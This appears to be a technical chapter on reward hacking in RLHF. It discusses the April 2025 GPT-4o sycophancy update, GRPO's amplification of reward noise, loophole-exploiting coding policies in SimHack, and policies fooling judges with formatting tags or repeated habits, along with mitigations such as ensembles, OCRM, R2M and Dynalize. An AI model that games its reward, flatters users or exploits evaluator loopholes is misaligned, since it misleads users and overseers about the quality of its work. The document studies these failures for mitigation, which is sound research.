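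### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effect worse. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, gave a simpler explanation, that the update "focused too much on short-term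 feedback".

A small change in the weight of a reward can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering response one point less than a frank one, while user ratings give it two points more. If user ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering response scores 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1 points relative to the frank one. This is −0.1 at w = 0.3 and 0.2 at w = 0.4. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of flattery over frankness by about 1/7 at w = 0.3 and by about 55 at w = 0.4. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published neither its weights nor tests of the separate changes, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

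The checks before release failed partly because they resembled the reward. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new model in small trials, measured partly by thumbs-up ratings. A policy trained to earn users' approval will tend to do well in a test of users' approval, whether or not its answers have improved. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It has since said it will add one and will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the trials look good.

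## How do these problems make each other worse?

Poor exploration, noisy credit assignment, unstable updates and reward-model errors occur together in a training run, and each can worsen the others. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes reward hacking to three interacting factors: a reward that compresses many human values into one number, an optimizer that searches hard for high scores, and policies and evaluators that adapt to each other.

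These problems can form a loop even if the reward model is frozen. Wider search finds more responses that the reward model overrates, and precise token credit reinforces whatever raised their scores. Large or noisy updates then move the policy toward responses that the reward model scores less accurately. As the policy exploits these errors, its responses become more alike, so the next update has smaller real differences in quality to learn from. Researchers have measured parts of this loop, but no published experiment seems to have followed all of it in one run.

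### How much of a winning score is error

In the earlier example, a response's true quality and the error in its score are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The highest of 16 independent normal values is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 16 responses is on average about 1.97 points above the mean. Quality accounts for 80% of the variance in the scores, and therefore for 80% of this 1.97-point margin.

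Now suppose that training has made the responses more alike, so that the standard deviation of their quality is only 0.3, while the errors are as large as before:

| | Quality spread 1 | Quality spread 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error's share of the variance | 20% | 74% |
| Winner's lead in score | 1.97 | 1.03 |
| Part due to quality | 1.58 | 0.27 |
| Part due to error | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Winner's advantage after division by the standard deviation | 1.77 | 1.77 |

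Most of the winning response's lead now comes from the reward model's errors, even though those errors have not grown. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the lead shrinks by almost half, which at least makes the update smaller. The division restores the update to full size.

Li and colleagues also argue, more generally, that normalization magnifies mostly noise if the noise in the scores has a larger variance than the true differences in quality. Their policies improved when they dropped the division, but on mathematics, where the rewards were exact, dropping it made little difference.

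Image generation provides similar evidence. *GARDO* (2025) reports that reward models often give similar images almost the same score, and that removing the division by the standard deviation of rewards reduced exploitation of the reward model. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also identifies this division as a cause of overestimated advantages.

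The figure of 74% depends on the errors being independent across responses. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, much of the error is shared. The shared part shifts all 16 scores equally, so the baseline removes it. The remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, and their share of the variance falls to 41%. Similar responses probably do have similar errors, so the table may overstate the problem within a group. However, comparisons within the group can't correct the shared error, so if all 16 responses flatter the user, none gets a lower advantage for it.

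Independence also matters from one round to the next. Errors that vary randomly between responses push the policy in different directions and largely cancel over many updates, but an error tied to a recurring feature, such as a confident tone, pushes the policy the same way each time. The table therefore shows how much of an update can come from error, but not how fast quality will fall.

### Wider search and the onset of exploitation

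In this example, drawing more samples does no harm by itself. The best of 1,000 responses leads by 3.62 points, and 80% of that lead still reflects quality. More sampling becomes risky when the reward model makes very large errors on a few rare responses. A response with a probability of 0.001 is almost four times as likely to appear in a group of 64 as in a group of 16, whether it is excellent or overrated.

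In *SimHack* (October 2026), Deng, Bie and Ponomareva provide the most detailed evidence on when such exploits take over. In 325 runs, they used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, with rewards from a program rather than a learned reward model. Code earned half a point for compiling and three points for passing either the full tests or a weaker check with a deliberate loophole. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a test function but didn't show it, so the policy could write its own, and the weaker check would run the policy's version.

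Deng and colleagues define the onset of exploitation as the first training step at which at least half of the responses use the loophole. Policies that used the loophole more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. For the same starting policy, onset depended on the order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate, and it varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

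Sampling more responses per prompt could make reward hacking start earlier, which Deng and colleagues attribute to a higher chance of discovering the exploit. But with 16 prompts per update, going from 16 to 64 responses per prompt also raises the total from 256 to 1,024, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of larger groups from the effect of sampling more responses overall.

Starting with easy problems also led to earlier onset of exploitation than many other orders, possibly because the hard problems then come late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with the exploit. Leaving aside the half point for compiling, suppose one response in a group of 16 uses the loophole. If no other response solves the problem, GRPO gives the exploit an advantage of 3.87. If eight others solve it legitimately, they raise the group's average reward, which reduces the exploit's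 advantage to 0.88.

*SimHack* uses a simulator that tracks, for each prompt, the probability that a response is correct, uses the loophole or does neither. The simulator learns how each sampled outcome changes these probabilities, including for other prompts. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, the researchers used it to predict the median onset for eight untried recipes with the larger model. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. Both errors were exactly zero for the recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because most of its runs never reached onset, in which case the researchers recorded the last step.

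They also used the simulator to choose four prompt orders. In real training, these delayed the onset of exploitation by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders, and the policy solved slightly more problems before onset without exploiting the loophole. The loophole was the same in every run, so its existence alone doesn't determine when a policy will exploit it. The timing may work differently with a learned reward model, because many small stylistic features can each raise the score a little.

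Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested group size with a learned reward model. They trained a one-billion-parameter policy on TL;DR summaries, using GRPO without the division and a reward model fitted to labels from a larger "gold" model. Final win rates, measured with the gold model, were 26.2%, 21.0% and 23.2% for groups of 4, 8 and 16. These differences are smaller than the standard deviation across seeds at group size 8, which was 5.4 points. The total number of responses per update was fixed, so larger groups meant fewer prompts rather than a wider search. This may be why the result differs from Deng and colleagues'.

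Neither experiment varied the number of samples and the accuracy of the reward model in combination. Li and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, but only when generating responses from policies that had finished training.

### Faster learning of a false bonus

Precise token credit makes a policy learn faster which words raise the score, whether or not they improve the response. In the earlier example, it took about 1,600 responses to detect that a wording adds 0.1 to the score. Suppose that wording is a flattering phrase that adds no quality. If better credit reduces the unrelated variation in the score from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.2, 64 responses are enough. The policy then learns to flatter 25 times as fast, and it would learn a real improvement that adds 0.1 to the score equally fast.

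This is an inference from how credit assignment works. No published experiment appears to have varied token credit and label noise together. Chen and colleagues' argument against assigning credit to single tokens concerned random noise, whereas the danger here is credit that accurately reflects a wrong score.

The closest experiment compares algorithms that differ in how they calculate the advantage of a whole response. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately bad, hand-made reward to train models that process images and text. The reward was 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A larger model judged that 67–68% of responses exploited the reward after training with RLOO, compared with 48–53% after GRPO. Yao and colleagues argue that RLOO passes on the extreme reward more efficiently, while GRPO's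 normalization dilutes it. They add that exploration under such a reward can find better exploits instead of better answers.

The scale of the reward may explain much of the difference. If one response in a group of eight contains the phrase, RLOO gives it an advantage of 6 and GRPO gives it 2.65. If all rewards were a tenth as large, RLOO would give it 0.6 and GRPO would still give it 2.65. RLOO could then be the less exploitable algorithm, unless the optimizer compensates for the difference in scale. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks large differences in reward and magnifies small ones. This can protect against a crude exploit but also amplify noise when rewards are nearly equal.

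### Large steps and less accurate scores

A noisy update moves the policy without necessarily improving it. Suppose each of 1,000 updates moves the weights 0.002 in a useful direction and 0.1 in a random one, in units where the KL divergence is half the squared distance from the initial weights. The useful steps add up to 2. The random steps partly cancel and add up to about 3.2. The divergence is then about 7, with 2 from the useful steps and 5 from the random ones. With twice the learning rate and half as many updates, the useful distance is still 2, but the divergence rises to about 12. If the reward model becomes less accurate with distance, the higher learning rate makes it less accurate without any more useful movement.

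Ono and colleagues found that as the KL divergence grew during ordinary training, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, the level of guessing. A growing share of responses also got an advantage with the wrong sign, so the update reinforced responses it should have discouraged, or the reverse. The gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

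They then changed the updates without changing the reward model. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how little the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage A_j. If h_j is the reward model's internal representation of the response and h̄ is the group's average, that smallest change has the size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}, \qquad \tilde A_j = A_j\Big(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big)$$

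The update uses Ã_j in place of A_j, and a larger ε makes the update more conservative. With ε = 0.2, a response with an advantage of 0.5 keeps 60% of it at a distance of 1 from the group's average representation. At a distance of 5, the advantage becomes −0.5, because a small change in the reward model would be enough to reverse its sign. In the group-size test, the method reversed the update for 40% of responses.

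With the same reward model, the method raised the final win rate from 21.0% to 60.0% and kept the reward model's accuracy around 60%. This is direct evidence that unreliable updates help move a policy toward responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. The size of the effect varies, however. On summarization, the method did no better than ordinary training for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy (66.0% against 66.9%). Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings using the win rate measured by the gold model, which developers can't do when the true reward is unknown.

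*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* links the size of the gradient to the reward model's accuracy. Its theory begins with pairs of responses that mean almost the same thing but get very different scores. Suppose the true rewards of such a pair differ by at most 0.5, while the reward model's scores differ by more than 3. If such pairs make up a share P of those the policy samples, the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

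$$2\big(\sigma(3) - \sigma(0.5)\big)^2 P \approx 0.22\,P$$

Sharp peaks in the score are therefore a sign of error, and a policy on such a peak loses a lot of reward when its weights change slightly. The proof assumes a continuous space of actions, which text doesn't have, and looking for sharp peaks won't reveal a reward model that is wrong over a wide, flat region.

The paper also tracked a one-billion-parameter policy during training on summaries, periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy. After each replacement, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's loss on the policy's responses all fell. These measurements don't show which change caused which.

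One experiment makes a causal link more plausible. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on school mathematics, with scores from a language model judge that knew the correct answers. Without regularization, the policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a penalty on large gradients it rose to 67.8%, and with a KL penalty to 55.5%. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the gradient grew as the policy began to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

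Noisy updates don't always make exploitation worse. When Noukhovitch and colleagues tested asynchronous training on summaries, stale responses slowed the policy's progress, but the win rate at a given divergence stayed the same. Ordinary gradient descent also tends somewhat to favour flat regions. If an exploit depends on one exact phrase, noise in the weights may make the policy lose it.

### When the contrast disappears

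Even one overrated response can distort the comparison with the others in its group. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a good answer a score of 8 and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords a score of 20. The average over the group of four is 9, so GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. Subtracting the average is enough to make the good answer's advantage negative, although Pan and colleagues blame standardization. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the two advantages would be −1 and +11.

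If the exploit spreads, the contrast can disappear. In the control run of an experiment on Dynalize, a method for keeping the reward accurate during training, stories collapsed to one theme. It is unclear how much of the usual loss of variety comes from exploiting reward errors, because training on an accurate reward can also narrow the policy.

With program-checked rewards, a loss of contrast means that every response in a group earns the same reward. *PAPO* (2026) found that the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training with right-or-wrong rewards, while accuracy levelled off. A learned reward model rarely gives responses exactly the same score, so training continues on the small differences that remain, even if they are mostly noise.

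When a policy's responses lose contrast, later corrections also become slower. Suppose 99% of a policy's responses flatter the user, and developers fix the reward so that frank responses score one point more than flattering ones. A group of 16 responses has only a 15% chance of containing a frank one. If one adjustable weight controls the choice between flattery and frankness, the policy gradient is about 0.01 (0.99 × 0.01), compared with 0.25 when half the responses flatter. Returning to an even split takes about eight times as long from 99% flattery as from 90%.

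Dividing by the standard deviation helps here. In large groups, it makes the gradient at 99% about ten times larger, because a rare frank response gets a large advantage. This speeds up recovery when the reward is accurate, although the same division amplifies noise when it is inaccurate.

### Better rewards and the other factors

A more accurate reward model should weaken the whole loop, and several experiments varied its accuracy along with another factor. In Gao and colleagues' scaling laws, larger reward models let the policy move further before quality fell. Ono and colleagues found that their cautious updates helped most when the reward model had only 116,000 training comparisons, and helped less when it had more. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the cautious updates, but at 0.005 and 0.01 the cautious updates improved on ordinary training.

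The evidence that the gradient penalty helps most with weaker reward models comes from only three repetitions of the whole training process. With the strongest reward model, periodically replacing the reference model worked slightly better than the penalty. Each repetition used a different starting policy as well as a different reward model, so the starting policies may explain some of the difference.

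Yao and colleagues tested their hand-made rewards on models of different sizes. The better reward scored an answer's structure and also compared its keywords with those of a reference answer. It reduced exploitation from 42.6% to 25.5% for a model with 2 billion parameters, and from 18.3% to 11.9% for one with 32 billion. These are relative reductions of 40% and 35%, so the benefit of a better reward hardly depended on model size. The effect of the algorithm did depend on size. DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits, had an exploitation rate of 67.2% at 2 billion parameters, about the same as RLOO, and 45.5% at 8 billion, slightly lower than GRPO.

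### When more samples or variety help

More samples can correct the distortion in Pan and colleagues' example. The three responses that aren't overrated have an average score of 5.33. With 15 such responses and one overrated one, the group average would be 6.25 instead of 9, so the good answer, which scores 8, would have a positive advantage. This works only if few of the added responses share the overrated one's flaw.

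*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found such a benefit in training that used a language model as judge for part of the reward. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 64 raised the score on one moderation task from 0.17 to 0.65 and on another from 0.53 to 0.62. With 128 responses, the first score fell to 0.55 and the second rose to 0.64. The paper attributes the gains to more reliable comparisons between responses. Moderation decisions are also easier to check than the quality of an essay, so the model has less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.

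Greater variety among responses helps if it adds more real differences in quality than new errors. In the best-of-16 example, restoring the spread of quality from 0.3 to 1 reduces the error's share of the variance from 74% to 20%. But if the more varied responses are so unfamiliar that the spread of errors also rises, from 0.5 to 1.5, the error's share is still 69%. Li and colleagues' diversity bonus improved quality on some tests, which suggests that the added differences in quality can outweigh the added errors, though they didn't measure the reward model's errors directly.

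Fresh labels change the value of exploration most, because people can then correct the score of an overrated response once it is discovered. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization decreased over successive rounds of retraining, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds.

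## Can the reward model be kept accurate while the policy changes?

A reward model makes mistakes on the policy's new responses because it was trained on comparisons of old ones. Developers can collect new comparisons, use the old comparisons differently, or bring in another evaluator. These remedies provide very different amounts of new information about what people want.

In the earlier length example, a straight line fitted to answers of 100 to 300 words gives a 700-word answer 7.8 points. Suppose people now judge answers of 600, 700 and 800 words, whose true qualities are 3, 1.75 and 0. A line fitted only to the new labels slopes downwards, which corrects the error but ranks 100-word answers above 300-word ones. A line fitted to all six lengths is almost flat, so it gives every length nearly the same score. A reward model that can represent a curve finds the peak at 400 words when fitted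 to all six. Fresh labels therefore help most when developers keep the old ones and the reward model is flexible enough to fit both.

### New judgements on new responses

According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 because their reward models were unreliable on high-scoring responses, which were too rare in the data. They collected new comparisons of responses from the updated models, retrained the reward model, and started each round of policy training from the supervised model.

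The 2025 study tested these choices in simulation. Its policy had 410 million parameters and its reward models had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters served as the rater. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled them, and the policy trained against a new reward model for 6,000 PPO steps. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the KL penalty did little to limit overoptimization.

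In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence if the policy had restarted from the supervised model, even when each reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons. The fourth reward model then had no more data than the first, so the improvement must have come from fresher responses. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. A fixed-size sample from the pool did only slightly better than the newest data, which suggests that pooling helped mostly by adding data. The gain may be smaller for developers who start with far more labels.

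Retraining the reward model did not fix a policy that had already exploited it. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, which the researchers attribute to the policy's loss of entropy. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable option, although it discards whatever the earlier policies had learned.

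Every version still showed some overoptimization after four rounds. In each round, the distribution of the reward model's scores moved closer to the gold model's at first, then away at high divergence. A retrained reward model is accurate near the responses that raters have just judged, and training then moves the policy beyond them.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), which Ackermann and colleagues proposed in July 2025, needs no new labels. It retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

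$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here π_ref is the policy that generated the responses being compared. If the current policy is three times as likely as π_ref to generate one response and half as likely to generate the other, the pair's loss is multiplied by 1.5. The labels need no correction, because people's choice between two given texts doesn't depend on which model generated them.

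In the length example, suppose the policy now writes answers of 200 and 300 words and none of 100. The reweighted line has a slope of 0.75 instead of 1 and predicts 6.75 for a 700-word answer. That is closer to 1.75 than the original prediction of 7.8 was, but it is still badly wrong, because reweighting does not add any judgements of long answers.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that with N comparisons, the corrected reward model's loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

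$$W\Big(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + C\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\Big)$$

with probability 1 − δ. W is the largest possible weight, C is the largest possible loss on one pair, and 𝔑_N, written with a fraktur R in the formula, measures how easily this type of reward model can fit random labels. The bound goes to zero as N grows, but W can be enormous. If the current policy gives every token in two 50-token summaries 10% more probability, the pair's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Keeping the second term constant as W rises by a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many comparisons.

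To avoid such extremes, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. This turns a weight of 13,800 into about 1.01, so the retrained reward model is trained on almost the same data as before. They used the full weights only in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the correction made the reward model more accurate near the current policy.

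OCRM nevertheless improved the language models. On TL;DR summaries, it raised a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.9% to 73.6% on average over three seeds, with a gold model as both rater and judge. With GPT-4.1 nano in both roles, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Training took 19% longer. But OCRM also replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy whenever it retrains the reward model, and tests with a single seed separate the two changes:

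| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value model reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference policy accounts for most of the gain, though it adds no information about preferences. Lowering the KL coefficient also helped PPO, but less than OCRM did. Retraining the reward model adds a further 1.1 points with two stages and 4.2 with three. The standard deviation across seeds was two to three points in the main experiment, so these single runs are weak evidence that the reweighting itself works.

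### Feeding the policy's internal state to the reward model

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce R2M, which gives the reward model the hidden states that the policy's last layer computes for each token. They found that responses with similar hidden states tended to get similar reward scores and the same preference label. These vectors also change as the policy trains, so they carry information about the policy that the text alone doesn't.

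R2M adds an attention module that combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's representation of the response. The hidden states get little weight at first and more as training goes on. After each policy update, R2M trains the attention module and the scoring layer on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treating them as winner and loser. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, which keeps the extra computation small.

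A second term in the loss makes the scores within a group more distinct. It standardizes the scores, converts them to probabilities and minimizes their entropy. Scaling all the gaps between scores equally doesn't change the entropy, because the scores are standardized. The entropy falls when one response scores far above the rest. Huang and colleagues argue that random noise cancels over many groups, but a consistent error would not.

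With RLOO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 policy, R2M produced these length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen, ordinary | 28.4% |
| With hidden states, never updated | 24.4% |
| With random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% |
| R2M | 34.5% |

Updating the scoring layer alone helped somewhat, and also using the hidden states helped further. R2M's responses were shorter than ordinary RLOO's, so length doesn't explain the gain. On TL;DR summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

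The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% for the Llama policy. But these comparisons use responses from a dataset, so they don't measure accuracy on the policy's own responses, where proxy shift occurs. R2M gives the reward model new information about the policy, but it takes its preference labels from the reward model's own scores, so errors in those scores may carry over into the labels. For example, if a flattering response gets the top score in its group, the update treats it as the preferred response.

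### Several reward models, and why they err together

An ensemble of reward models can show where scores are unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores. One was the average, another was the lowest score, and the third subtracted a charge for disagreement:

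$$R_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\text{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

The lowest score and the charge for disagreement are both pessimistic, because they lower the reward of a response about which the models disagree. Three invented responses show what each rule can catch, with λ = 0.5:

| True quality | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
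| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average ranks the second response above the first because of one faulty score. Both pessimistic rules correct this ranking. None of the rules corrects the score of the third response, which all five models overrate.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the rater and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 responses, the pessimistic rules prevented overoptimization, while averaging did not when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold reward.

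Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but any two with different pretraining seeds gave the highest score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as a policy trained against one of them.

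Reward models that started from the same pretrained model agreed with each other more, including about responses that reward models with different pretraining scored much lower. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single reward models. In Coste and colleagues' ensembles, all members shared the same pretraining.

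Even the more varied ensembles had errors in common. Summaries became too long when the reward was quality and too short when it was factual accuracy, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. A different seed doesn't remove a pattern that is present in the comparisons themselves. If each of k reward models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average score has an error variance of

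$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big)$$

If the correlation between reward models' errors is ρ = 0.75, averaging five models reduces the error variance by only 20%, and adding more models can't reduce it by more than 25%. With ρ = 0.25, five models reduce it by 60%. Disagreement between the models also underestimates their error, because it reflects only the part they don't share.

Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, one ensemble member may score every response to a prompt three points lower than the others do. It will then always supply the lowest score, even if it ranks the responses poorly. Eisenstein and colleagues put the members on a comparable scale by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that keeps the sum of each pair's two scores near zero.

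Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles require. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews this work and reports that ensembles protect better against reward hacking when each member has its own small set of adapter weights than when members share everything except their last layer. This fits the idea that members need to differ in more than their final layer. In the simulations of repeated retraining with 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging and taking the lowest score both came close to the result of pooling the data.

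### When to seek uncertainty and when to avoid it

The optimistic methods described earlier reward responses of uncertain quality, while pessimistic ensembles penalize them. The right choice depends on whether someone will judge the response.

Suppose response A has a known quality of 1, and B is equally likely to have a quality of 1.5 or −0.5, for an average of 0.5. If the reward model is frozen, choosing B instead of A loses 0.5 on average every time, and nobody learns B's true quality. If a label will reveal B's quality, the first trial still loses 0.5 on average, but afterwards the policy can use whichever response is better. The expected quality is then 1.25, which is 0.25 more than always choosing A, so two further uses recover the average loss from the trial. One noisy comparison reveals less than this label, so in practice recovering the loss takes longer.

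In the same run, developers can use the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses raters see and train the policy on conservative scores. The information-directed method already partly separates label selection from policy training, since it uses disagreement within its ensemble to select pairs for labelling but gives the policy no bonus for that disagreement.

Neither approach detects errors that all the reward models share. If every member of an ensemble overrates flattery by the same amount, there is no disagreement to penalize or to trigger a request for a label. Finding such an error requires an evaluator that did not learn from the same comparisons.

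### Penalties written during training

Dynalize, which Baldo and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a separate language model for this. Every five training steps, the model GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent responses with their reward scores, and labels that show which responses the update would reinforce. It looks for bad habits among those and describes at most one new habit as a penalty. The habit must appear in responses to at least two prompts, and a second check rejects penalties that overlap with existing ones. A smaller model then checks every training response against the current list, and the reward becomes

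$$r_t(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where 𝓑_t is the list at step t, h_j is 1 if the response shows habit j and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. Dynalize drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it. The model that writes the penalties works in the background, so the policy doesn't have to wait for it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks. For clinical counselling, the reward model came from psychologists' annotations, and the test was MindEval, in which a language model plays a patient and a judge rates the conversation from 1 to 6. For creative writing, they used a public reward model fitted to people's preferences between stories, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which runs from 0 to 100:

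| Task and training | Best test score | Final test score | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the test scores fell. Dynalize's test scores also fell from their peaks, but by less. Its final policies still beat the best checkpoints of ordinary training, so even perfectly timed early stopping would not have matched them, although the margin on MindEval was only 0.11 points.

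The policy learned to repeat certain habits. In counselling, ordinary training increased the share of replies that began with "Okay" from almost none to about 60%. The share grew similarly under Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered this habit. By the end, over 90% of the ordinary policy's replies showed at least one of the 20 habits that Dynalize had found. The ordinary policy averaged more than four of these habits per reply, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. In creative writing, almost all of the ordinary policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the policy's reasoning before the answer, although the reward model doesn't score that reasoning. The share of this reasoning that mentioned the internet forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

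Dynalize can only penalize a habit that has already appeared. If 1% of responses have a flaw, a random sample of 32 contains at least two examples only about 4% of the time. The penalty can also come too late. Once all 16 responses to a prompt start with "Okay", it lowers their rewards equally and leaves the advantages unchanged.

Baldo and colleagues also used the discovered habits to retrain the counselling reward model. They paired responses that triggered no penalty with responses to the same prompt that triggered at least one, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 or so. The reward model's accuracy on its test set rose from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits were new. Training on conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient did not prevent the decline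 either. Dynalize did better than the reward model alone in both settings.

This is evidence that a list of known exploits doesn't make a reward model safe to optimize. It is weaker evidence about fresh human labels, because no human judged the new pairs. The preferred response in each pair also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so any habit that the old model overrated and Dynalize missed could enter the new data as a good example.

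GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and judged the main tests. Two other language models also rated the counselling conversations, and their ratings showed similar or larger gains, so the result doesn't depend on GLM's ratings alone. But one of MindEval's five criteria is natural, unformulaic language, which closely matches what the penalties target. That criterion accounts for about half of Dynalize's late lead of 0.45 points, and the average lead on the other four is about 0.29.

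The results include no human evaluation of the trained policies. This matters because the penalties override a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. One penalizes offering the patient a choice between two ways forward, and another penalizes reassurance that an exercise won't be a burden. GLM 5.2 classed these as flaws, but a psychologist might find some of them useful. Outside researchers can't check the counselling experiment because its data and reward model are private, but the writing experiment uses public prompts and a public reward model.

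### When the policy and its evaluator drift together

If the reward model is updated during training, it and the policy may converge on the same error, a risk that a frozen reward model doesn't have. Their agreement can then look like evidence that both are right.

R2M labels response pairs using the reward model's own scores, which could reinforce the model's errors. Suppose the reward model scores a flattering response 0.1 points above a frank one. In a simplified version where training adjusts only this lead, a gradient step of size 1 on the pairwise loss raises it by σ(−0.1), or about 0.48. After three steps the lead is 1.2. If people supplied the labels and preferred the frank response 60% of the time, repeated small steps would instead bring the lead to log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. Training on its own labels makes the reward model more confident and increases its agreement with those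 labels, but teaches it nothing about people's preferences.

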